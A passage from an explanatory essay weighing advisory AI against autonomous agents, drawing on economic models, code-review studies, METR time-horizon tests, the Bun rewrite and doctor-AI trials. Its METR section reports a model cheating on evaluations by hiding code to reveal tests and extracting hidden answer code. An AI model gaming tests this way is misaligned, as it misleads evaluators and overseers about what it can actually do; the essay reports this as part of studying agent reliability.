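Ide and Talamàs then add AI, which turns computing power into any number of identical agents with a fixed level of knowledge. An autonomous agent can be a worker or a solver, or work alone, while a non-autonomous one can only answer people's questions. In their model, total output is higher with autonomous AI.

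A simplified version of their model illustrates how large the difference could be. Take 100 people who can each solve half their problems, and enough computing power for 1,000 agents that can each solve 80%. On their own, the people produce 50 units. If AI can only advise, five agents are enough to answer all their questions, so output rises to 80 and the other 995 agents are unused. If AI is autonomous, those 995 work alone and produce another 796 units, for a total of 876. Advisory AI therefore captures 30 of the 826 units that autonomous AI would add, or under 4%.

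Most of that gap comes from two assumptions. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is abundant compared with human time, and that there is more work than people and AI together could do. If there were only enough computing power for five agents, their best use would be to advise people, and the captured share would be 100%. It would also be 100% if the economy needed only 100 contracts drafted, because people with advisers would get as many right as the agents would. Autonomy is worth a great deal where there is a lot of useful work that nobody has time for, such as searching old scientific papers for overlooked results, but much less to a town that needs a fixed number of planning decisions.

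The model also leaves out the main reason for wanting approval, which is to prevent damage, because it counts a failed attempt as producing nothing and doing no harm. In the example, the 995 agents working alone fail 199 times. If each failure did four units of damage, where a person in the same position would have noticed they were stuck and stopped, that damage would cancel out the 796 units the agents produced.

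Autonomy also changes who gains. If the 1,000 agents can work alone, each can earn 0.8, so anyone who wants one as an adviser has to pay that much. Twenty workers sharing an adviser pay 0.04 each and keep 0.76. If AI can only advise, the idle agents have no other use, so competition drives the price of advice to zero and the workers keep the full 0.80. Ide and Talamàs similarly find that non-autonomous AI tends to help the least knowledgeable people most, whereas autonomous AI mainly helps the most knowledgeable, who can use it for routine work and concentrate on hard problems. When autonomous AI is only as good as the people who were already workers, the least knowledgeable lose, because they have to compete with it and the best solvers stop helping them and support AI workers instead.

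Restricting AI to advice would therefore reduce output but could make incomes more equal. Ide and Talamàs note that most real systems lie between their two extremes.

### If people are needed anyway

So far this section has assumed that the agent can do the whole job without people. But if people must do part of it for reasons other than approval, they will still limit its speed after the approval step is removed. Economists call such essential tasks "weak links" because a shortage of any one of them holds back everything else.

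Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of economic growth on this idea. In its simplest form, total output *Y* depends on the output *Y*ᵢ of each task:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. With two tasks and σ = 1/2, the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂). If each task produces 2, total output is 1. If AI makes the first task's output infinite, total output rises only to 2, because the second task still produces 2.

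*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) derives a general ceiling for this kind of process. Even unlimited automation multiplies output by at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)), where θ is the automated part's weight in output before automation and σ measures how easily tasks can be substituted for one another. With θ = 0.8 and σ = 1/2, the ceiling is 5, the same as Amdahl's law gives when a person does 20% of the work. If the tasks are even harder to substitute, with σ = 1/4, the ceiling is only 1.7.

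Advisory AI comes closer to matching autonomous AI when a job has other weak links, meaning tasks that people must do under either system. Suppose that approving AI work takes 5% of a job's original time, and things that AI can't do, such as visiting a site or deciding what the client wants, take another 15%. Even with unlimited AI speed, the advisory system can make the job at most 5 times faster. The autonomous system needs no approvals, but the other 15% limits it to 6.7 times. Advice therefore captures about 71% of the autonomous system's gain, compared with nearly zero if the autonomous system could do the whole job without people. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives a similar example from research, where computers can invert a matrix almost instantly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

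How long this helps advisory AI depends on how long the weak links last. Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links have been automated. Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes a real economy, and Jones and Tonetti call their figures preliminary. They also had to ask a ChatGPT research tool which tasks had been automated in the past, a step they describe as "heroic".

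The timing is also disputed. In a reply, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor puts growth in the original analysis's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come sooner than the analysis assumes. If so, the tasks that now limit both agents and advisers could disappear within years.

In their history of automation, Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. A rule that people must always approve AI work would likewise keep one task in human hands while everything around it sped up. The loss could be small at first and very large a few decades later, unless people found ways to approve more work per hour.

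### What happened to code review

Software companies have had an approval step for years. A developer submits a batch of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before it becomes part of the program. AI has made pull requests much quicker to write, so code review is a good place to see what happens when human approval becomes the slowest step.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The main estimates use the 564 developers with at least three active months, and compare each one's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

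The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other things at the company were also changing, so the more cautious estimate is that AI accounts for a rise of roughly 1.5 times. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers were not simply cutting their work into smaller pieces.

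The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but this pattern is what one would expect if reviewers had too much to approve.

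These figures give a rough estimate of how much stricter approval would have limited output. If the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the share with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, the number with a comment grew by a factor of about 1.7, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. If the company had required comments on 39% of pull requests, and reviewers had commented on no more than they did, the total could have grown only by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 3.1.

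That isn't a hard limit, though, because developers who spend less time writing code could spend more of it reviewing. This company had set a target for merged pull requests but none for careful review. People still read much of the code, but the company ended up merging about a third of it without any human review.

Pull requests that humans reviewed with comments remained slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth took 63 hours or more from first change to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall delay fell because fewer pull requests went through careful review. As He and colleagues put it, the company kept pace "by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster".

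Code quality didn't visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the human review had not been catching anything important, or perhaps the damage may take longer to appear, since these measures miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The study by He and colleagues can't rule out either explanation. It also covered only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what developers could spend on it.

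The evidence from open-source software is mixed, but approval can evidently become a formality even without a company target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears if the figures are weighted by contributor. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing received the least scrutiny, the reverse of the pattern for work by people alone.

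### From code to finished software

Even perfectly efficient review would not guarantee more useful software. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main code-sharing website, to see how far the gains from AI extend. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. They compared each pair over the 30 weeks after adoption.

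The table gives the increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Autocomplete" suggests code as the developer types. The agents in the last column write and edit code themselves, while the developer supervises.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
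| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Adding agents that work unsupervised for longer periods brings the combined increase to about 180% for commits and 30% for releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, so more code can replace very little of the work of turning it into a product.

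Some of the increase may reflect a burst of enthusiasm, since people tend to try new tools when they are starting something. The researchers ran the same comparison for two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting the packaging tool Docker was followed by a lasting rise of 23%, far below the 109% for supervised agents. The results for releases are less certain. Most developers had made no release in the weeks before adoption and had to be left out, and the increase was 29% for users of Claude Code but close to zero for users of two other agents.

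The pattern is consistent with people being the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that approval in particular is the cause. Before software is released, somebody has to decide what to build, make the parts work together, test them and judge whether the result is good enough. Demirer and colleagues didn't measure how long people spent on each task. Their model also assumes that AI output has no value until a person has reviewed it, unless AI has fully automated that stage. That assumption is too strong for at least some software, because the company that He and colleagues studied was merging about a third of its pull requests without human review.

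An agent that could do all the steps before a release might remove much of the bottleneck, but people would still have to want the software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall across four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. If the bottleneck is users' attention, a developer who lets an agent release apps on its own will gain little over one who approves each release.

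## Do long tasks need an AI that acts for itself?

A patient company could accept the delay of waiting for a person's approval. Tool AI would have a worse problem if advice didn't work on some tasks, however long people were willing to wait. This is most likely to be true of long tasks, where each step depends on what happened at the one before. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, describes such tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already failed. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

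### Planning ahead or asking along the way

An adviser could write out the whole plan before anyone starts. Suppose a job has ten steps, and each step can turn out in three ways. The plan needs one instruction for the first step, three for the second, nine for the third and so on, up to 19,683 for the tenth, or 29,524 in total. For a job with twenty steps, the total is about 1.7 billion.

This assumes that every sequence of outcomes needs its own instruction. If only the latest outcome mattered, the ten steps would need 28 instructions, one for the first step and three for each of the other nine. Recipes and emergency checklists are short for this reason. Debugging is harder to plan because the right next step can depend on everything the programmer has tried.

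The alternative is to ask the adviser again after each step, as with a satnav. If the driver misses a turning, the satnav plans a new route from where the car is, so it doesn't need a plan for every possible mistake. This takes the driver almost no extra effort, since he has to drive anyway. It takes much more of a person's time if she has to follow the work just to keep the adviser informed. At two minutes a step, a job of 1,000 steps would take 33 hours of her attention. If the plan covered the likely outcomes and she consulted the adviser only about surprises, say on one step in twenty, she would need 100 minutes.

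An advisory AI can handle a long task if someone keeps telling it what has happened and it is good enough to work out what to do next. Gwern doubts that it would be as good at this as an agent.

### Does acting make an AI more intelligent?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern describes a tool as a system that learns from a fixed dataset and then answers questions. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to work on each problem. He expects these choices to make agents better than tools even at pure prediction.

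One of his examples is active learning, in which a system picks the data it would learn most from. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature at which a metal part fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If she tests parts at random temperatures, she needs roughly 1,000 tests to find the answer to within about a degree. If she tests one at 500 degrees, then one at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, she needs only ten. Reducing the error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε random tests, but only log(1/ε) well-chosen ones. Few real problems can be divided this neatly, and Gwern, who takes the result from a survey of active learning, notes that it applies to a toy problem.

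But an adviser can do this too. It recommends a test at 500 degrees, the engineer runs the test and reports the result, and the adviser recommends the next one. The gain comes from choosing the right tests, and having a person approve ten of them barely reduces it.

Gwern gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. No person could have approved all its choices. It first learned to predict the next move in human games, then played against itself and learned from its wins and losses. Gwern credits this self-play with raising it from professional to superhuman strength. Self-play let it explore positions that never came up in the human games. A program that only imitates people can go badly wrong when an opponent plays a move so poor that no person would have tried it.

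But all those unapproved moves took place inside a computer, where they couldn't hurt anyone. The trained program can either play its chosen move or suggest it to a human player, as Karnofsky said of Watson. AlphaGo is good evidence that acting during training helps, but it doesn't show that an AI also has to act when people use it.

Most of the "actions" on Gwern's list are things like focusing on part of an input, spending longer on a hard problem, choosing training examples and searching for a better network design. A chat assistant could do all of these and still leave every decision in the outside world to its user. Gwern is probably right that a system with fixed data and fixed computation would fall behind, but most people who want tool AI would allow it much more freedom.

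His argument is stronger where the useful data don't exist until somebody acts. A robot arm moving at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements would contain almost no successes to learn from. The robot has to try its best guess, see what happens and try something slightly better. Running a factory may be similar if no simulation of it is accurate enough. An adviser could still learn from the results when managers followed its advice, but only as fast as they acted on it and only from what they were willing to try.

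YouTube's recommendation system falls somewhere between an adviser and an agent. It looks like an adviser because viewers choose what to watch. But according to Gwern, YouTube moved from predicting the next video to a method that accounts for the later effects of its recommendations, and a lead researcher called the change the site's biggest single launch improvement in two years. This method helps advisers compete with agents, but it does so by training them to influence people.

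### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can choose only to communicate, as a tool does. Where acting helps, the agent can do better. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough future for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

The proof is correct, but it only compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. By the same reasoning, the best possible flying car is at least as good as the best possible ordinary car, because it can always stay on the road. People still buy ordinary cars because flying cars are expensive and hard to build, and mistakes in the air tend to be worse.

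Agents have similar drawbacks. Gwern acknowledges that giving a system more choices makes it harder to build and can greatly increase the computation needed to train it. The agent also has to learn when not to act. Suppose letting it act saves a company $20 a job, but once in every 1,000 jobs it acts when it should have asked and does $50,000 of damage. The damage averages $50 a job, so the company would do better with an adviser. The proof still holds, because a perfect agent would have asked in exactly those cases, but the company doesn't have one.

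The proof also leaves out the person who uses the tool. If that person knows something the agent doesn't, the agent can't match the person and the tool together just by choosing not to act. It would have to consult the person, and the best possible agent might be one that consults people about nearly everything.

### When errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the job, it will complete a 100-step job 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A reviewer who catches and corrects half of its errors raises the success rate to 99.5% per step and 61% for the whole job.

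The reviewer helps a better agent less on the same job. At 99.9% per step, the agent succeeds 90% of the time alone and 95% with the reviewer, a gain of 5 percentage points instead of 24. But people also give better agents longer jobs. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job an agent can finish with a given chance of success. At 99% per step, the agent has an even chance of finishing 69 steps alone and 138 with the reviewer. At 99.9%, the figures are 693 and 1,386. As long as the reviewer can still catch half of the errors, she helps a better agent just as much on the hardest jobs it can attempt.

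All these figures assume that errors are independent. Suppose instead that an agent misreads the instructions in one job out of ten, gets ten of that job's 100 steps wrong, and makes no errors in the other nine jobs. It is still right on 99% of steps, but it finishes 90% of its jobs rather than 37%. The reviewer should then check whether the agent has understood the job instead of reading every step. The figures also assume that she never introduces errors. If she spoiled one correct step in 200, she would cancel out the benefit of catching half the agent's errors.

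The other big assumption is that the agent can't recover from a mistake. If it finds and repairs nine out of ten of its own errors, it finishes 90% of 100-step jobs without any reviewer. But if one error makes every later step wrong too, the expected number of wrong steps rises from 1 to 37. This is a particular danger for systems that only imitate experts, because experts rarely end up in the situations that the system's mistakes create. Practice gives an agent experience of its own mistakes, which supports Gwern's argument about learning, although the agent could practice before anyone uses it.

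### How long a task can agents finish?

METR has tested AI agents on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks, records how long each task takes them, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

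The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% one. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. A company that wanted to let an agent run its payroll unsupervised would care most about the 99% horizon, but METR doesn't report it, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

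Real agents fail less evenly than this. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Requiring human approval on the tasks GPT-5 always completes would slow them down without improving the results, but to skip approval there, somebody would have to know in advance which tasks those are.

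Many of these tasks are now too easy for the best agents. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relying partly on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He adds that no model was good enough at work that called for judgement. If errors were independent, a reviewer who caught half of them would double the length of task a model could finish, which is equivalent to less than four months of progress at the rate Faisal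 gives.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can usually score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Its human testers are also new to each project, so an employee who knew the project well might need much less time.

Cheating makes the results still harder to interpret. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. A person who had to approve each action might have stopped some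 of them.

Agents score much lower on tests that are closer to ordinary office work. One such test is GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. It covers 11 fields and allows eight hours per task. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed only 12% of the tasks, and every agent scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Safety filters held some models back in fields like cybersecurity and biology, so the scores partly reflect what companies allow their models to do. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents doing real research at OpenAI and Google manage much shorter tasks than forecasts based on METR's results suggest, and that the gap is growing.

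These tests measure agents working alone, without a comparison group of people using the same model as an adviser, so they can't show what share of autonomy's gains an adviser would capture. For example, if lawyers can do the legal tasks in GDPx, autonomy brings no gain there for an adviser to capture.

### When people step in

OpenAI's records of its own research give a better idea of how much agents still depend on people. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure doesn't show how many of those tasks would have failed without intervention. OpenAI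 also used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

OpenAI published newer figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 13% in March. The rate for two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%. OpenAI cautioned that part of the increase may have come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated.

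The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. An agent that can monitor a training run overnight is useful even if someone else has to start the run.

People also still supplied most of the ideas. The researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its core ideas. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said that an idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. In those conversations, Codex acted as an adviser and helped with the part of the research where agents are weakest.

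### Rewriting Bun

Agents can do very long tasks when a computer can check the work. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate 535,496 lines of it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Claude took 11 days and cost around $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the project looking good.

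Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, then read the resulting guide and tried the process on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy translated each file, and at least two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong. About two minutes into the first full run, the copies started interfering with one another's files, and Sumner had Claude change the instructions to forbid the commands responsible. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and looking for problems like this. When he found one, he changed the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

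After about two days, the agents had translated all the code, but none of it worked. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes another 12 hours of fixing roughly 1,600 errors reported by the compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. In the simple calculation about independent errors, any one of these would have ruined the job, but here the agents could fix them because the compiler listed them. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks, which didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Sumner accepted the new version only when it passed every test on every type of computer that Bun supports. The port still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

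At two minutes each, approving the agents' 6,502 changes would have taken Sumner 217 hours, or more than five working weeks. If this time were simply added to the 11 days, the port would have taken about seven weeks, and Sumner would still have got nearly 90% of the time saving. But two minutes is only enough for a glance, because the port added about a million lines of code. Reading them at 500 lines an hour would take one person about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year.

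Sumner instead approved the plan and the finished result, and relied on automatic checks and his own monitoring in between. The agents had a lot of autonomy, but their work couldn't reach users until he accepted it. By the definitions used for the refund shop, they were executors with approval, although a single approval step covered a million lines.

### Research without a test suite

Research rarely comes with a million automatic checks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when the data given to a prediction model have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for computing. The two papers' authors then graded the results as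 if reviewing for a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The study's researchers rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators had estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%. Most had also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which didn't happen.

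The agents started with ideas much like those of the original authors, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents also had AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished draft and never recommended acceptance. These reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have reconsidered the whole approach, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

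A researcher who checked in for half an hour each day could perhaps have sent the AIs back to their better ideas, but the study didn't test this. People intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but never to change the direction of the research. If a few decisions about direction would have been enough, supplying the human judgement that long research projects need would take little of a researcher's time. But few researchers would want to approve each of the hundreds of experiments.

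Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw similar failures, but companies have released stronger models since. In November, some OpenAI researchers were still making a related complaint, that agents lacked "research taste", according to Infobae.

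### Why mathematics doesn't settle it

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, and software can check one written in a suitable formal language. Some mathematicians work with AI by suggesting approaches and deciding which to pursue, while some AI systems work on problems unattended. Comparing the scores from these two ways of working may still not show how much autonomy adds.

Suppose mathematicians with an interactive system solve 50% of a set of hard problems and an unattended system solves 60%. The unattended system might have a better model or far more computing power. It might also have made a hundred attempts at each problem and been scored only on the best. The mathematicians might have known little about the subject or worked on those problems for years. Any of these could account for a ten-point gap in either direction.

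Famous results are even harder to compare, because a mathematician usually brings a problem she already cares about, while a company can run its system on hundreds of open problems and announce only the ones it solves. The label "interactive" can also mislead. A system that spends three hours between the mathematician's questions running its own searches and discarding its own failed proofs is acting as an agent during that time.

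## What happens in experiments when AI advises people?

An experiment can measure the captured share if it scores people alone, people with an AI adviser, and the AI alone on the same tasks. Many experiments don't score the AI alone, because the researchers only wanted to know whether its advice helped. In those that do, people tend to score higher with the advice than without it, but the AI alone tends to score higher still.

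### Better than people, worse than the AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. They distinguish augmentation, where a person with AI does better than a person alone, from synergy, where the pair also does better than the AI alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, an AI diagnoses 90%, and the doctor with the AI's advice diagnoses 80%. This is augmentation without synergy, and a hospital that cared only about correct diagnoses would let the AI decide.

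On average, they found that people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), but worse than whichever of the person and the AI did better alone (no synergy). The effect sizes were 0.64 and −0.23, measured in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary within a group.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI than language models, but the pattern has persisted. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

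AI agents did most of the newer analysis, from finding papers to extracting numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

Advice can capture a large share of the AI's advantage over people, even without synergy. In the 2024 analysis, where the AI was better than people, its advice raised their scores by 0.74 but left them 0.54 short of the AI. The AI's advantage was therefore about 1.28, and advice captured 58% of it (0.74/1.28). This figure is rough because it combines averages from experiments that measured different things. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat people alone by 0.46, and letting the AI work alone offered no gain.

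In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its view and a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that giving the AI only the parts of a task it is clearly better at might work better. In the newer experiments, combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too. But if the AI finishes its parts without a person deciding anything, it is doing more than advising.

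### From 11% to 78%

The captured share varies a lot between experiments. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 to doctors in a randomized trial. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a newer system with doctors who treat skin conditions. The table compares their results with those from two tasks in an older experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss.

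| Task | Reported by | People alone | People with AI | AI alone | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 69% | 73% | 78% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 90% | 73% | No gain to capture |
| Diagnosing written cases | Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Answering questions about skin conditions | Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

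The hotel and bird tasks used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was equally accurate at both. People with AI did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, but much better than it at classifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, better AI creates a problem for advice, because AI will outperform people at more tasks, and those are the tasks on which people are worst at judging its advice.

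Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors, 24 of them still in specialist training, an hour to work through up to six cases. The doctors who could use GPT-4 did barely better than those with only their usual resources. The result is also dated, because GPT-4 is from 2023, and the estimate that doctors captured 11% of GPT-4's advantage is very uncertain. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial is compatible with GPT-4 having lowered the doctors' scores by 4 points or raised them by 8. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than unaided doctors in the trial, so the captured share could be anywhere from −25% to 50%. The 16-point advantage is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

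Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial didn't test any of these explanations. GPT-4 did raise scores in a similar trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 doctors answered questions about how to manage a patient's care.

### Overruling good advice and accepting bad advice

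The trial by Chanda and colleagues makes it possible to see where the value of advice gets lost. Each of its 46 doctors answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with passages from its sources, and could then change their own. The published counts imply this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Doctor's final answer correct |
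|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 473 | 467 |
| Correct | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Correct | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **736** | **608** |

The AI was right 644 times, 36 more than the doctors were with its help. The doctors overruled correct advice 67 times, including six times when they had first answered correctly and then changed their answer. They were right 31 times when the AI was wrong.

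They also abandoned a correct answer 17 times after seeing a wrong one from the AI, which suggests they accepted bad advice. These mistakes left them with lower scores than if they had worked alone, but not lower than the AI's, because the AI had made the same mistakes and a person can score below it only by overruling good advice.

If the doctors had accepted all the correct advice and ignored all the wrong advice, they would have got 692 decisions right, and the captured share would have been 139%. Together, the doctors and the AI knew enough to beat either one alone, but the doctors often couldn't tell who was right. In the 219 decisions where only one of them started with the correct answer, the AI was the one that had it 78% of the time. A doctor with no particular reason to doubt the advice would have done better to accept it. But doctors who always accept the advice add nothing to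 it, and the hospital is then in effect using an autonomous system whose decisions a doctor signs.

Showing sources had mixed effects. When the AI was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. But when the AI was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the AI, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. A source can seem to support a wrong answer because it is about the right disease, even if it doesn't answer the question. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which answers came with convincing sources.

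The trial also had no comparison group of doctors who reconsidered each question without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. It used only questions for which the AI had rated its sources sufficient, which may have made the AI look better than it would on the full range of questions doctors ask.

Doctors with a stronger model show the same pattern. A later version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized study from April 2026 in which 101 American doctors wrote plans for cases adapted from real requests for a specialist's advice. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with whatever resources they liked. They did better with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but worse than leading AI systems working alone, so the captured share measured against those systems was between 0 and 100%.

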